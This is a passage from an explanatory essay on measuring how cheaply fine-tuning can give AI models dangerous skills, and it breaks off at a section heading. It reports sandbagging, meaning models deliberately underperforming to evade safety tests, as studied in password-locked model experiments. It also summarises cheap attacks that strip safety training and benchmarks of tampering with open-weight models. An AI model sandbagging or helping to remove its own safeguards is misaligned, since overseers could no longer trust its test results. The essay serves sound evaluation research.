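# Teachability with a small data budget as a measure of risk in dangerous capability assessment

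## What is fine-tuning, and why do safety testers use it?

Before releasing an AI model, developers test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Some developers first fine-tune the model, which means giving it extra training, because an attacker might do the same. If the model then does well, testers may be unable to tell whether fine-tuning unlocked a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. This difficulty led to the idea of teachability, which means how little training data, computing power and expertise it takes to bring a model to a stated level of a skill.

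### How a model acquires skills

A language model is a computer program that turns input text into output text through a long series of multiplications and additions with billions of numbers, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts contributed to, describes a weight as the strength of one connection between two simple processing units. Training adjusts these strengths. gpt-oss-120b, which the American company OpenAI released in August 2025, has about 117 billion weights (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025), and they fit in a file of about 65 gigabytes.

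Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years on a single chip. The model learns subjects such as chemistry and French because they help it predict text, not because developers teach them individually, so no developer has a full list of what a model can do when pre-training ends.

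Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model that a developer trains further on a large collection of radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and to train that assistant to refuse dangerous requests. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, also called supervised fine-tuning, someone collects requests paired with good answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the model gives those answers a high probability. The good answers must come from people or another model able to write them.

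Reinforcement learning against a grader doesn't require example answers. The model attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring kind of attempt more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program that checks the result; elsewhere, developers rely on human ratings. The model has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reward. If it solves a task in 20% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If it solves the task in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is below 1%, and training makes little progress. A grader that gives partial credit reduces this problem.

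Neither kind of fine-tuning has to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. For example, one part of a model might be a table of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA expresses the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 entries, under 1% of the original number, and the saving in memory makes it much cheaper to train a large model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of programs for stripping the safeguards from open models and testing what remains, offers LoRA alongside full fine-tuning for this reason. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) includes an older result in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-weight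 Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. That was the cost of getting the model to stop refusing requests, and it is little guide to the cost of giving a model abilities it lacks.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would be of real use to a person planning harm. Testers give the model questions or practical tasks and score the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and the ability to act autonomously. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a scheme for evaluating extreme risks, which *FUSE* (2026), a framework for combining such tests, lists among the closest earlier work. Phuong and colleagues then turned the scheme into tests of a model's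 ability to hack, spread itself, and reason about itself.

Developers need a capability threshold to judge whether a model's score is too high. This is a level of ability that a developer names in advance, together with what it will do if a model gets there, such as add safeguards, tighten security, or perhaps hold the model back. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, describes company policies of this type as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements that the company has committed to meet. OpenAI, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, another for cyber, and a third for AI self-improvement. Such tests affect releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

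The public version of a model can score well below what an attacker could get out of it. If the model refuses a question, testers don't learn whether it knew the answer. Elicitation is everything testers do to get a model's best performance on a task, including prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Poor elicitation also lowers the score, and testers can't tell from the results whether the model was badly elicited or incapable.

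*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* reports an experiment on this confusion. The researchers trained language models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to fully restore an ability, and training on one hidden ability could restore others, even some behind a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations to train on. This is good evidence that a little fine-tuning finds abilities that simple prompting misses. The researchers also warn that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, which could happen once a model's hidden skills exceed its testers'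 own.

Attackers may also add skills to a model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat removing safeguards and adding harmful capabilities as two uses of fine-tuning. Testing a model only as released cannot measure the capabilities an attacker could add. OpenAI says tests of a downloadable model should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", and it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might before releasing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists pre-release testing for deliberate retraining among its priorities for such models.

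Practice is less consistent than that suggests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing "helpful-only" variants, which are versions without the usual training to refuse. Google DeepMind reported using tools, prompting and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the other five, which include Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, though companies may do more than they publish. Testing a helpful-only variant reduces refusals, but it doesn't show what the model could do after training aimed at a harmful skill.

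### How an attacker comes to retrain a model

To retrain a model, an attacker needs either its weights or a company that will do the training.

The easiest way to get a model's weights is to download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and retrain. The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts the best of these 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models can run on modest hardware. For example, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, though retraining takes more hardware than running them. According to Casper and colleagues, users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

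Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't monitor what people do with them or take them back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

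Weights can also be leaked or stolen. A thief would avoid the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To misuse the stolen model, the thief would then need only computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, according to RAND. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A leak is different from a break-in, and as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so theft looks most realistic for states and other very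 well-funded groups.

The last possibility is to have the developer do the fine-tuning. Some companies sell this as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of its closed model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy without holding the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten adversarial examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. As with the Llama result, the examples changed the model's willingness to answer. A customer has less freedom than someone with a downloaded model, since the company decides which training methods to offer and can inspect the data.

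*The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) describes fine-tuning access as a feature of most commercial offerings. OpenAI has since begun to shut down its self-serve fine-tuning, following a timetable in *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, so a newcomer with bad intentions can no longer use this route. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

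### A score that rises from 20% to 60%

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model on 100 laboratory troubleshooting questions, each of which requires it to identify the likely cause of a failed experiment. The version the developer plans to release answers 20 correctly. Testers then fine-tune it on 2,000 similar problems with good answers, none of which appear in the test, and it answers 60 correctly.

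One reading is that troubleshooting was a latent skill, one that the model had from earlier training but did not show when simply asked. On this reading, the model had already learned enough to answer 60 of the questions, because its pre-training data included many papers, manuals and forum posts about failed experiments. Before fine-tuning, it gave vague advice or stopped at the first plausible cause, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to give. The small size of the data set supports this reading. If each example runs to 500 tokens, the whole set comes to a million tokens, less than a millionth of the trillions used in pre-training. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training.

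The other reading is that the model could not troubleshoot until the fine-tuning data taught it how. On this reading, the examples contained facts and rules of diagnosis that were new to the model, and it applied them to new questions. A million tokens is tiny compared with the pre-training data, but it is still about 750,000 words, as much as several textbooks, and can hold a good deal of laboratory know-how.

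Both readings predict a score of 20 and then 60, so the scores cannot show which is correct. Keeping the test questions out of the training set rules out memorised answers, but a diagnostic rule learned from the training examples would work on new questions just as well as one the model already knew. The training method does not settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) rejects any general rule that demonstrations teach new behaviour while reinforcement learning only strengthens existing behaviour, or the reverse. It argues that good enough demonstrations can pass on behaviour the model would never have produced by itself, and that reinforcement learning under tight constraints may only amplify behaviour that was already within reach.

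The researchers in the password experiment knew that the model had the abilities because they had hidden them. Testers of a new model do not know what abilities it already has. The 40 extra correct answers may also be a mixture, with the model already knowing the cause in 25 of those cases and learning it from the examples in the other 15. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a theoretical paper on what models learn from fine-tuning, treats distinguishing existing knowledge from new learning as essential to capability evaluation.

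## Why might it not matter whether a skill was latent or taught?

In the troubleshooting example, testers cannot tell how many of the 40 extra correct answers the model owed to its earlier training. For one purpose they may not need to know. Someone who wants to misuse the model cares whether it can diagnose a failed experiment, and may be able to run the same fine-tuning that the testers ran. As a series of premises, the argument goes like this:

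1. The harm that people can do by misusing a model depends on what an attacker can do with it.
2. Some attackers can retrain the model.
3. The training that produced the skill is within those attackers' means.
4. So the developer should count the skill as a capability of the model, whether the training unlocked it or taught it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, since none of them mentions where the skill came from.

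### Are the premises true?

Existing definitions in the field are close to the idea that harm depends on what an attacker can do. *FUSE* defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places a capability threshold at the level where access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. Neither definition depends on whether the skill was latent or taught. Both are about misuse, though, so a model that causes harm without an attacker needs separate treatment.

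Attackers can retrain an open-weight model. The assumption that they could also retrain a closed model is a prediction about its security. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that the developer's own employees could modify a closed model too.

The hardest premise to establish is that an attacker has the means to teach the skill. Good training data is more likely to be the bottleneck than computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tests whether filtering hazardous text out of pre-training data makes a model harder to misuse, considers an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Such an attacker almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Good data, however, could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert input to collect. So if testers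 used 2,000 expert-written examples, they have to ask whether an attacker could get anything similar, and whether an attacker able to write them would still need the model.

Whether a skill was latent or taught can still help indicate how much data someone would need to bring it out. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* says the distinction matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill with very little data, while a taught skill has a higher and more predictable barrier. The paper illustrates the latent case with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can add may need only one example to learn which kind of answer the user wants, whereas a model that can't add needs enough examples to learn addition.

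Testers who have directly measured how much data an attacker would need to get a skill from a model don't need to know whether the skill was latent or taught. The distinction is more useful when their measurements are incomplete. Suppose they fine-tune the model on 2,000 mediocre examples and its score doesn't change. If the skill is latent, a few better examples might still bring it out, so the failed attempt is weak evidence of safety. If the model lacks the skill, an attacker has to supply the missing information somehow, and choosing better examples can reduce the amount of data needed only so far.

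### Bounding attackers and bounding the model

Testers also fine-tune models to put an upper limit on what a model might do by itself if something it encounters in deployment sets off dangerous behaviour. A company that uses a model to write software, for example, might want to know the most often it would slip security holes into the code. In the Redwood Research post *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer calls this "generalization-bounding" elicitation. He distinguishes it from "human-bounding" elicitation, which puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it.

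When the adversaries are human, the testers stand in for the attackers, and the result is reliable if the testers are at least as capable. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists they stand in for and are more skilled. If someone publishes a better fine-tuning method, the contractors can read about it too. It isn't a mistake for this team to teach the model something new, as long as the attackers could do the same.

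The comparison gets harder over time for an open-weight model because training methods may improve a great deal after release. Clymer doubts that a developer can stand in for the entire machine learning research community. A developer whose model stays on secure servers can rerun the tests every few months and respond to the results.

The argument fails for the second purpose, because nobody retrains the model between the test and its deployment. Fine-tuning can then overstate the danger. The Redwood Research post gives the hypothetical example of training a model to evade safety tests by misbehaving only when it sees the date 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, could probably learn this, so a high score would reflect the training, not what the model would have done without it. Testers can avoid teaching the answer by training on tasks that differ from the test, but the model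 might then sandbag, or deliberately underperform, only on the test tasks, which the training didn't cover.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) encountered both problems in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of them with abilities hidden behind a password, and a second team had to work out which had hidden abilities. The second team classified one of the five correctly without fine-tuning and two with it.

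Training on a single correct demonstration of a task fully restored the performance that both models were hiding, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on hard science questions, and the team continued to wrongly suspect it. On tic-tac-toe, one demonstration gave most of the models near-perfect scores, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. One of the hiding models gained about 35 points on hacking puzzles, although the password raised its score by only 13. Training that same model on other tasks barely raised its hacking score, which is the gap that Clymer describes.

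Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train the model on the evaluated task, to remove any sandbagging without having to diagnose it. This is good advice for a misuse test, where the higher score is the relevant one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an outline for arguing that a model is too weak to enable serious cyberattacks, also treats sandbagging as less relevant when the argument covers only misuse. Sandbagging still matters somewhat, because a model that underperformed only for testers would lead them to underestimate what attackers could do with it.

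A developer worried about the model itself needs to know where a restored score came from. If the 40 extra answers came from a skill the model was hiding, its results on other tests are suspect as well, but answers learned from the training examples give no such reason for suspicion. A hidden skill is also a concern even if attackers can't bring it out, because the model might use it without their help. The experiment may also overstate how easy hidden skills will be to recover, since the researchers trained the model to sandbag, and a model that reasoned its way to hiding a skill might resist more.

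### Other cases where origin matters

Some models are available only through a service that doesn't offer fine-tuning. *FUSE* assumes an attacker who can only send queries, and who has general scientific literacy but no specialist expertise or laboratory. This attacker can't teach the model anything lasting, but might find a prompt that brings out a latent skill.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* defines a model as having a capability if it shows that capability in response to some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary. The researchers note that this definition covers what users of a hosted model could exploit, but not what people with the weights could easily add by fine-tuning.

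Testers who fine-tune a hosted model are using training as a substitute for prompts they failed to find. The skills that training unlocks are relevant, but any it teaches inflate the result. Performance can improve a lot without retraining. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques such as giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. If someone steals the weights, taught skills become relevant too, because the thief can fine-tune the model.

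Whether a skill was latent or taught also affects the choice of remedy. A developer can try to remove a latent skill by filtering the pre-training data for the next version or by "unlearning", which means editing the finished model to take knowledge out. Under the Google DeepMind paper's gold standard for removal, restoring the skill should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Complete removal therefore turns a latent skill into one that an attacker has to teach. Researchers dispute whether current unlearning methods meet this standard, though making the skill even somewhat harder to restore reduces risk.

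If the model never had the skill, the developer has nothing specific to remove. The developer could try to weaken the general knowledge that makes the skill easy to learn, but that would probably make the model less useful to legitimate users. Otherwise, the developer has to keep the weights private, restrict fine-tuning, or hope that suitable training data stays scarce.

The last case is forecasting. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied skills that small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly show. They found that fine-tuning on a task can make the skill appear in less capable models. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data and fitting a curve to the results, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the skill.

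A developer who wants to know what its next model will do without fine-tuning has a reason to care how fine-tuning changed the current one. If it brought out a skill that pre-training was already building, a larger model may well show that skill unprompted. If the examples supplied facts missing from the pre-training text, a larger model trained on the same text will still lack them. Snell and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, so applying their method to dangerous skills is an extrapolation.

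### The triviality objection

One objection is that with enough data, fine-tuning would teach almost any model to pass almost any test. If testers train a model on a billion tokens of virology papers, its virology score will probably go up a lot. So would the scores of many other models, including ones that nobody considers dangerous. If every model scores high after such training, the result gives a developer no reason to treat one model differently from another.

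*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear limit on how much elicitation testers should do. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and leaves the right amount as an open question.

Teachability depends on how much data a model needs to learn a skill, so a test of it is informative only with a small data budget. Suppose two models each score 20 on the troubleshooting test and can reach 60 with fine-tuning, but one needs 2,000 examples and the other needs 200,000. With no limit on the data, testers would report the same result for both. With a limit of 5,000 examples, only the first model would reach 60, a difference that would matter to a poorly funded attacker.

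But a small budget doesn't guarantee an informative test. In the tic-tac-toe case, one demonstration produced a nearly perfect score, but the model only needed to learn a single sequence of moves. The test questions have to require more than the training examples contain. METR advises against training on solutions to test tasks, and treats a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign.

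### Why the budget has to be small

A small budget matters partly because more attackers can afford it, and partly because less of the resulting skill comes from the released model as the budget grows. An attacker who adds 2,000 examples relies on that model for nearly everything, while one who adds a vast library and months of computing relies on it much less, and at the extreme doesn't need it at all.

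Researchers who build safeguards against retraining use this reasoning to decide which attackers to plan for. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) leaves out attackers willing to use a significant fraction of the pre-training computing power, because they could train a separate model with no safeguards. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) similarly assumes that an attacker with far greater resources could build a harmful model directly, which would make protecting the released one less relevant.

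A limit of 1% of pre-training compute rules out only the richest attackers. For gpt-oss-120b, that is 21,000 chip-hours, which would cost $42,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Many criminal groups could pay that. A budget that is a tiny fraction of pre-training can still be far more than a lone individual could afford, so testers have to set the limit with particular attackers in mind.

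They also need to compare the model with others already available. If an older open-weight model reaches 60 with the same 2,000 examples, releasing the new one adds little risk on this measure, however few examples it needs.

### Who has made the argument

Parts of the argument date to at least March 2024, when METR proposed measuring the capabilities a model could reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". METR told testers to sort a model's failures partly by how easy they are to fix. It called failures "spurious" if a little training data or better tooling would fix them across nearly all tasks, and told testers to fix these before scoring the model. Spurious failures include refusals and ignorance of a few generally useful facts, such as the current date. Supplying a missing fact is, strictly speaking, teaching, but METR allows it because it takes little effort.

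METR doesn't extend this to specialist knowledge. It counts a lack of expertise in a technical subject as a "real" failure, which testers should try to fix if it appears in practice tasks but not if it appears in the test. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with this method.

Later documents tie the amount of effort more closely to attackers. Google DeepMind's paper defines elicitation by the enhancement that "a motivated bad actor" would carry out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores company safety policies, quotes one policy under which elicitation resources should be extrapolated to those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point and asked for more detail on the resources it assumes attackers have.

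OpenAI comes closest to the full argument in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Its threat model for gpt-oss includes attackers who train the model to stop refusing and attackers who also train it in a dangerous subject. OpenAI counts the skills that result from either, and adds that training in ordinary science or cybersecurity could also produce a harmful skill as a by-product. These documents specify how hard testers should try, but they don't state that a skill taught within that limit counts as much as one the model already had. The general principle, that a skill's origin doesn't matter for misuse once teaching it takes few enough resources, is still an inference from them.

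## How can teachability be measured?

The argument about misuse depends on how little training is enough, so testers need a way to measure it. For a given model, task and required score, define B* as the smallest budget with which any available training method reaches that score:

B*(model, task, score) = the smallest budget b for which some available method, spending b, brings the model to at least that score on the task

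The lower B* is, the more teachable the skill. An attacker can teach the model the skill if B* is no larger than the attacker's data budget. A latent skill has a B* close to zero, because a handful of examples is enough to bring it out.

Companies that fine-tune models for ordinary work have a similar problem, since they pay people to label examples. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) define data efficiency as the number of examples a model needs to reach a desired level of performance. They summarise it as the model's average performance over all budgets from 0 to 5,000 examples. This average is convenient for comparing tasks, but a risk assessment needs the budget at which performance crosses a particular threshold, and two models with the same average can cross it at very different budgets.

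Another approach measures how much information a model absorbs in training. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, the answer carries 3 bits of information for it; at a probability of 1/2, it carries 1 bit. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* adds up the bits each training example carries just before the model first trains on it, then subtracts the bits that the same number of new examples would carry for the finished model. For example, if four training examples carry 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits, and each new example carries 1 bit for the finished model, the model has absorbed 9 − 4 = 5 bits. *Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to several families of models, finds that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example can be enough to bring out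 an existing skill. This supports treating latent skills as the near-zero end of the scale. But the measure doesn't capture an attacker's expenses, since an example that carries few bits may still be expensive to write.

### What goes into a budget

A budget has at least five parts: examples or tokens, the expertise to produce them, computing power, engineering skill, and time. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, compute, and effort among the ways researchers measure what it takes to retrain a model, and give this variety as one reason results are hard to compare.

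Spending less on one part of teaching a model may mean spending more on another. Reinforcement learning, for example, saves experts from writing answers, but someone has to build a grader and pay for the model's many attempts. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with training on demonstrations, using the same amount of computing for each. Reinforcement learning was better at undoing safety training and did less damage to the model's general abilities, although it used only the harmful questions and an automatic grader. The attack mostly unlocked abilities the model already had, so the result may not apply to skills it lacks.

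Because of these trade-offs, B* is usually a set of alternatives. For example, a model might reach the required score with 2,000 expert-written examples and one hour of computing, or with 500 questions, a reliable grader and 100 hours of computing. A group with money but no experts could use only the second recipe, while a lone specialist with a small computer could use only the first. The required score is within an attacker's reach if they can supply every part of at least one recipe that works.

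### From tokens to dollars

Computing is the easiest part to estimate. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (weight) for each token: about two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to change the weights. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as gpt-oss-120b, only the weights used count.

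An H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training. In practice it may achieve 40% of that. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. One pass through the training data would then cost roughly this much:

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
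|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.03 | $0.10 |
| 8 billion | 1 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 33 | $98 |
| 70 billion | 1 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.29 | $0.86 |
| 70 billion | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 292 | $860 |

Real bills would be higher, because developers often make several passes through the data and a large model may need many chips to fit in memory. Prices also vary. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. These factors don't change the conclusion much. The 2,000 troubleshooting examples from the earlier case come to a million tokens, and even ten passes over them on a 70-billion-weight model would cost less than $10.

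Reinforcement learning costs more because the model trains on its own attempts, which add to the token count. Eight attempts at each of 1,000 questions, at 2,000 tokens per attempt, come to 160 million tokens over ten rounds. Training a 70-billion-weight model on them would take about 47 H100-hours, or $138, plus the cost of generating the attempts. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and say it is unclear how much the need for training data would hold attackers back.

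### Running the measurement

Testers should fix the required score before they start, so that they can't adjust it to suit the result. In the troubleshooting case, suppose they require 50 correct answers out of 100 because a competent graduate student gets that many.

Evaluators then separate the training material from the test material. If test questions or close copies of them get into the training data, which is called leakage, a skill looks easier to teach than it is. Deleting exact duplicates isn't enough, because a reworded question can reveal the same answer. A stricter approach is to exclude whole types of laboratory failure from the training data and test whether the model can diagnose them.

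Testers also need a third set of questions for choosing between training settings. Suppose they train 40 versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 55%, and score each on the same 100 questions. Chance typically moves a score by about 5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best version would on average score about 66. Reporting that score would overstate the true rate by about 11 points. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to predicting people's ratings of words with language models, recommends keeping one sample of data untouched until the end, and the same precaution works here.

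The next step is to train separate copies of the model on increasing amounts of data. Je and Raffel did this for 30 tasks, including legal and medical ones, with an 8-billion-weight Llama model and between 50 and 5,000 examples. Just 50 examples raised accuracy on some tasks, while on others accuracy barely moved at first and then climbed sharply. The released model's score before this training did not reliably predict which would happen, so testers can't infer B* from it.

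When a skill has many parts, a model's performance may improve only after it has seen many examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* describes a simplified task in which a model must see every concept in a set before it can generalise. With 100 concepts and examples drawn at random, this takes about 520 examples on average. A tester who stopped at 200 examples might conclude that the model could not learn the skill.

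More data can also make a model worse. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), Llama models did best with 240 examples and often did worse with more. Je and Raffel handle such cases by giving each budget the best score reached at that budget or any smaller one. This is also right for risk assessment, because an attacker with 2,000 examples can choose to use 240.

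At each budget, testers search over settings such as the size and number of training steps. They then repeat the best configuration with different random seeds, which determine, for example, the order of the examples. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed entirely, depending on the seed. Those seeds applied to pre-training. The effect may be smaller in fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model, but a single run is still weak evidence of whether a model can be taught the task.

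Here are invented results for the troubleshooting case, with five seeds at each budget:

| Training examples | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | – |
| 100 | 29 | 26 | 33 |
| 500 | 44 | 37 | 52 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 57 | 63 |

The average crosses 50 between 500 and 2,000 examples. A straight line between those two points, with the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, gives an estimated crossing at about 840. The testers would have to train on 840 examples to confirm it.

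One of the five runs with 500 examples reached 52. With only 100 questions, that model's true level could easily be 47, so the testers should retest it on new questions. If the score holds up, B* is at most 500 examples for an attacker who can repeat the training and recognise the good run. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), so the share of successful runs is worth reporting as well as the average.

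All this takes little computing. Trying 40 settings once and repeating the best one five times, at each of the three training budgets, makes 135 runs. On a 70-billion-weight model, with one pass through the data per run, the training would take about 17 H100-hours and cost $50. Scoring the resulting models could well cost more than training them, and writing the 2,000 examples would probably cost more than both.

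Je and Raffel also offer a shortcut for when examples are hard to get. They take 32 labelled examples on which the model has low confidence and compare how training on each one would change the weights. When the changes are in similar directions, the model tends to learn the task from less data. Their method predicted the average height of the learning curve with an error of 8.6%. They tested it mainly on classification and question-answering tasks with known human scores, so for a dangerous skill it could help testers decide which data budgets to try, but it wouldn't replace the training runs.

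### How much the settings matter

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic evidence on how much results depend on the way testers train the model. They applied nine tampering methods to 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each fine-tuning method on each model, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model, including the defended ones, scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it.

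A weaker test would have been more reassuring. Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack limited to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. Against this attack, a defence called Booster, once tuned, cut the score of one 8-billion-weight Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned still scored at least 0.82.

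More data made less difference than stronger training. Increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores on one Llama model from about 0.63 to about 0.7. This is unsurprising because TamperBench measures the removal of refusals, so the result is a poor guide to how much data a new skill would need. The search over settings may matter even more for a new skill, since the model has more to learn, though this is a guess.

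The researchers discarded any run that cut the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. Otherwise, the search could pick a model that agreed to everything but was no longer very useful. When the search maximised harmfulness alone, one Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18%. A teachability test needs a similar rule, at least where the harmful task draws on general competence.

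### Why success and failure are not equally informative

If a model reaches the required score after training on 2,000 examples, B* is at most 2,000 examples plus whatever other resources the testers used, and later results cannot raise that limit. If the model fails with 500 examples, the testers have ruled out only the methods they tried. A better learning rate, better examples or a later technique might succeed with 500 or fewer.

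Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. They used password-locked models to compare ways of recovering such abilities. Fine-tuning worked best, and giving the model a few examples in the prompt worked moderately well. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs, was ineffective, so a team that tried only steering would have missed abilities the models had.

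Research on defences shows how large the error can be. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. The designers had relied on their own failed attacks and overestimated B* by a factor of ten or more.

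A success sets an upper limit on the required budget only if the testers count everything they used. If ten specialists spent a month writing the examples, the budget includes that work. If the testers needed 135 runs to find one that worked, the budget includes all 135, unless an attacker could learn the right settings without searching.

Testing can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a skill can be taught with little data than that it needs a lot. A claim that it needs a lot holds only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers, and it should include the date of the tests.

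### Whether the test measures the skill

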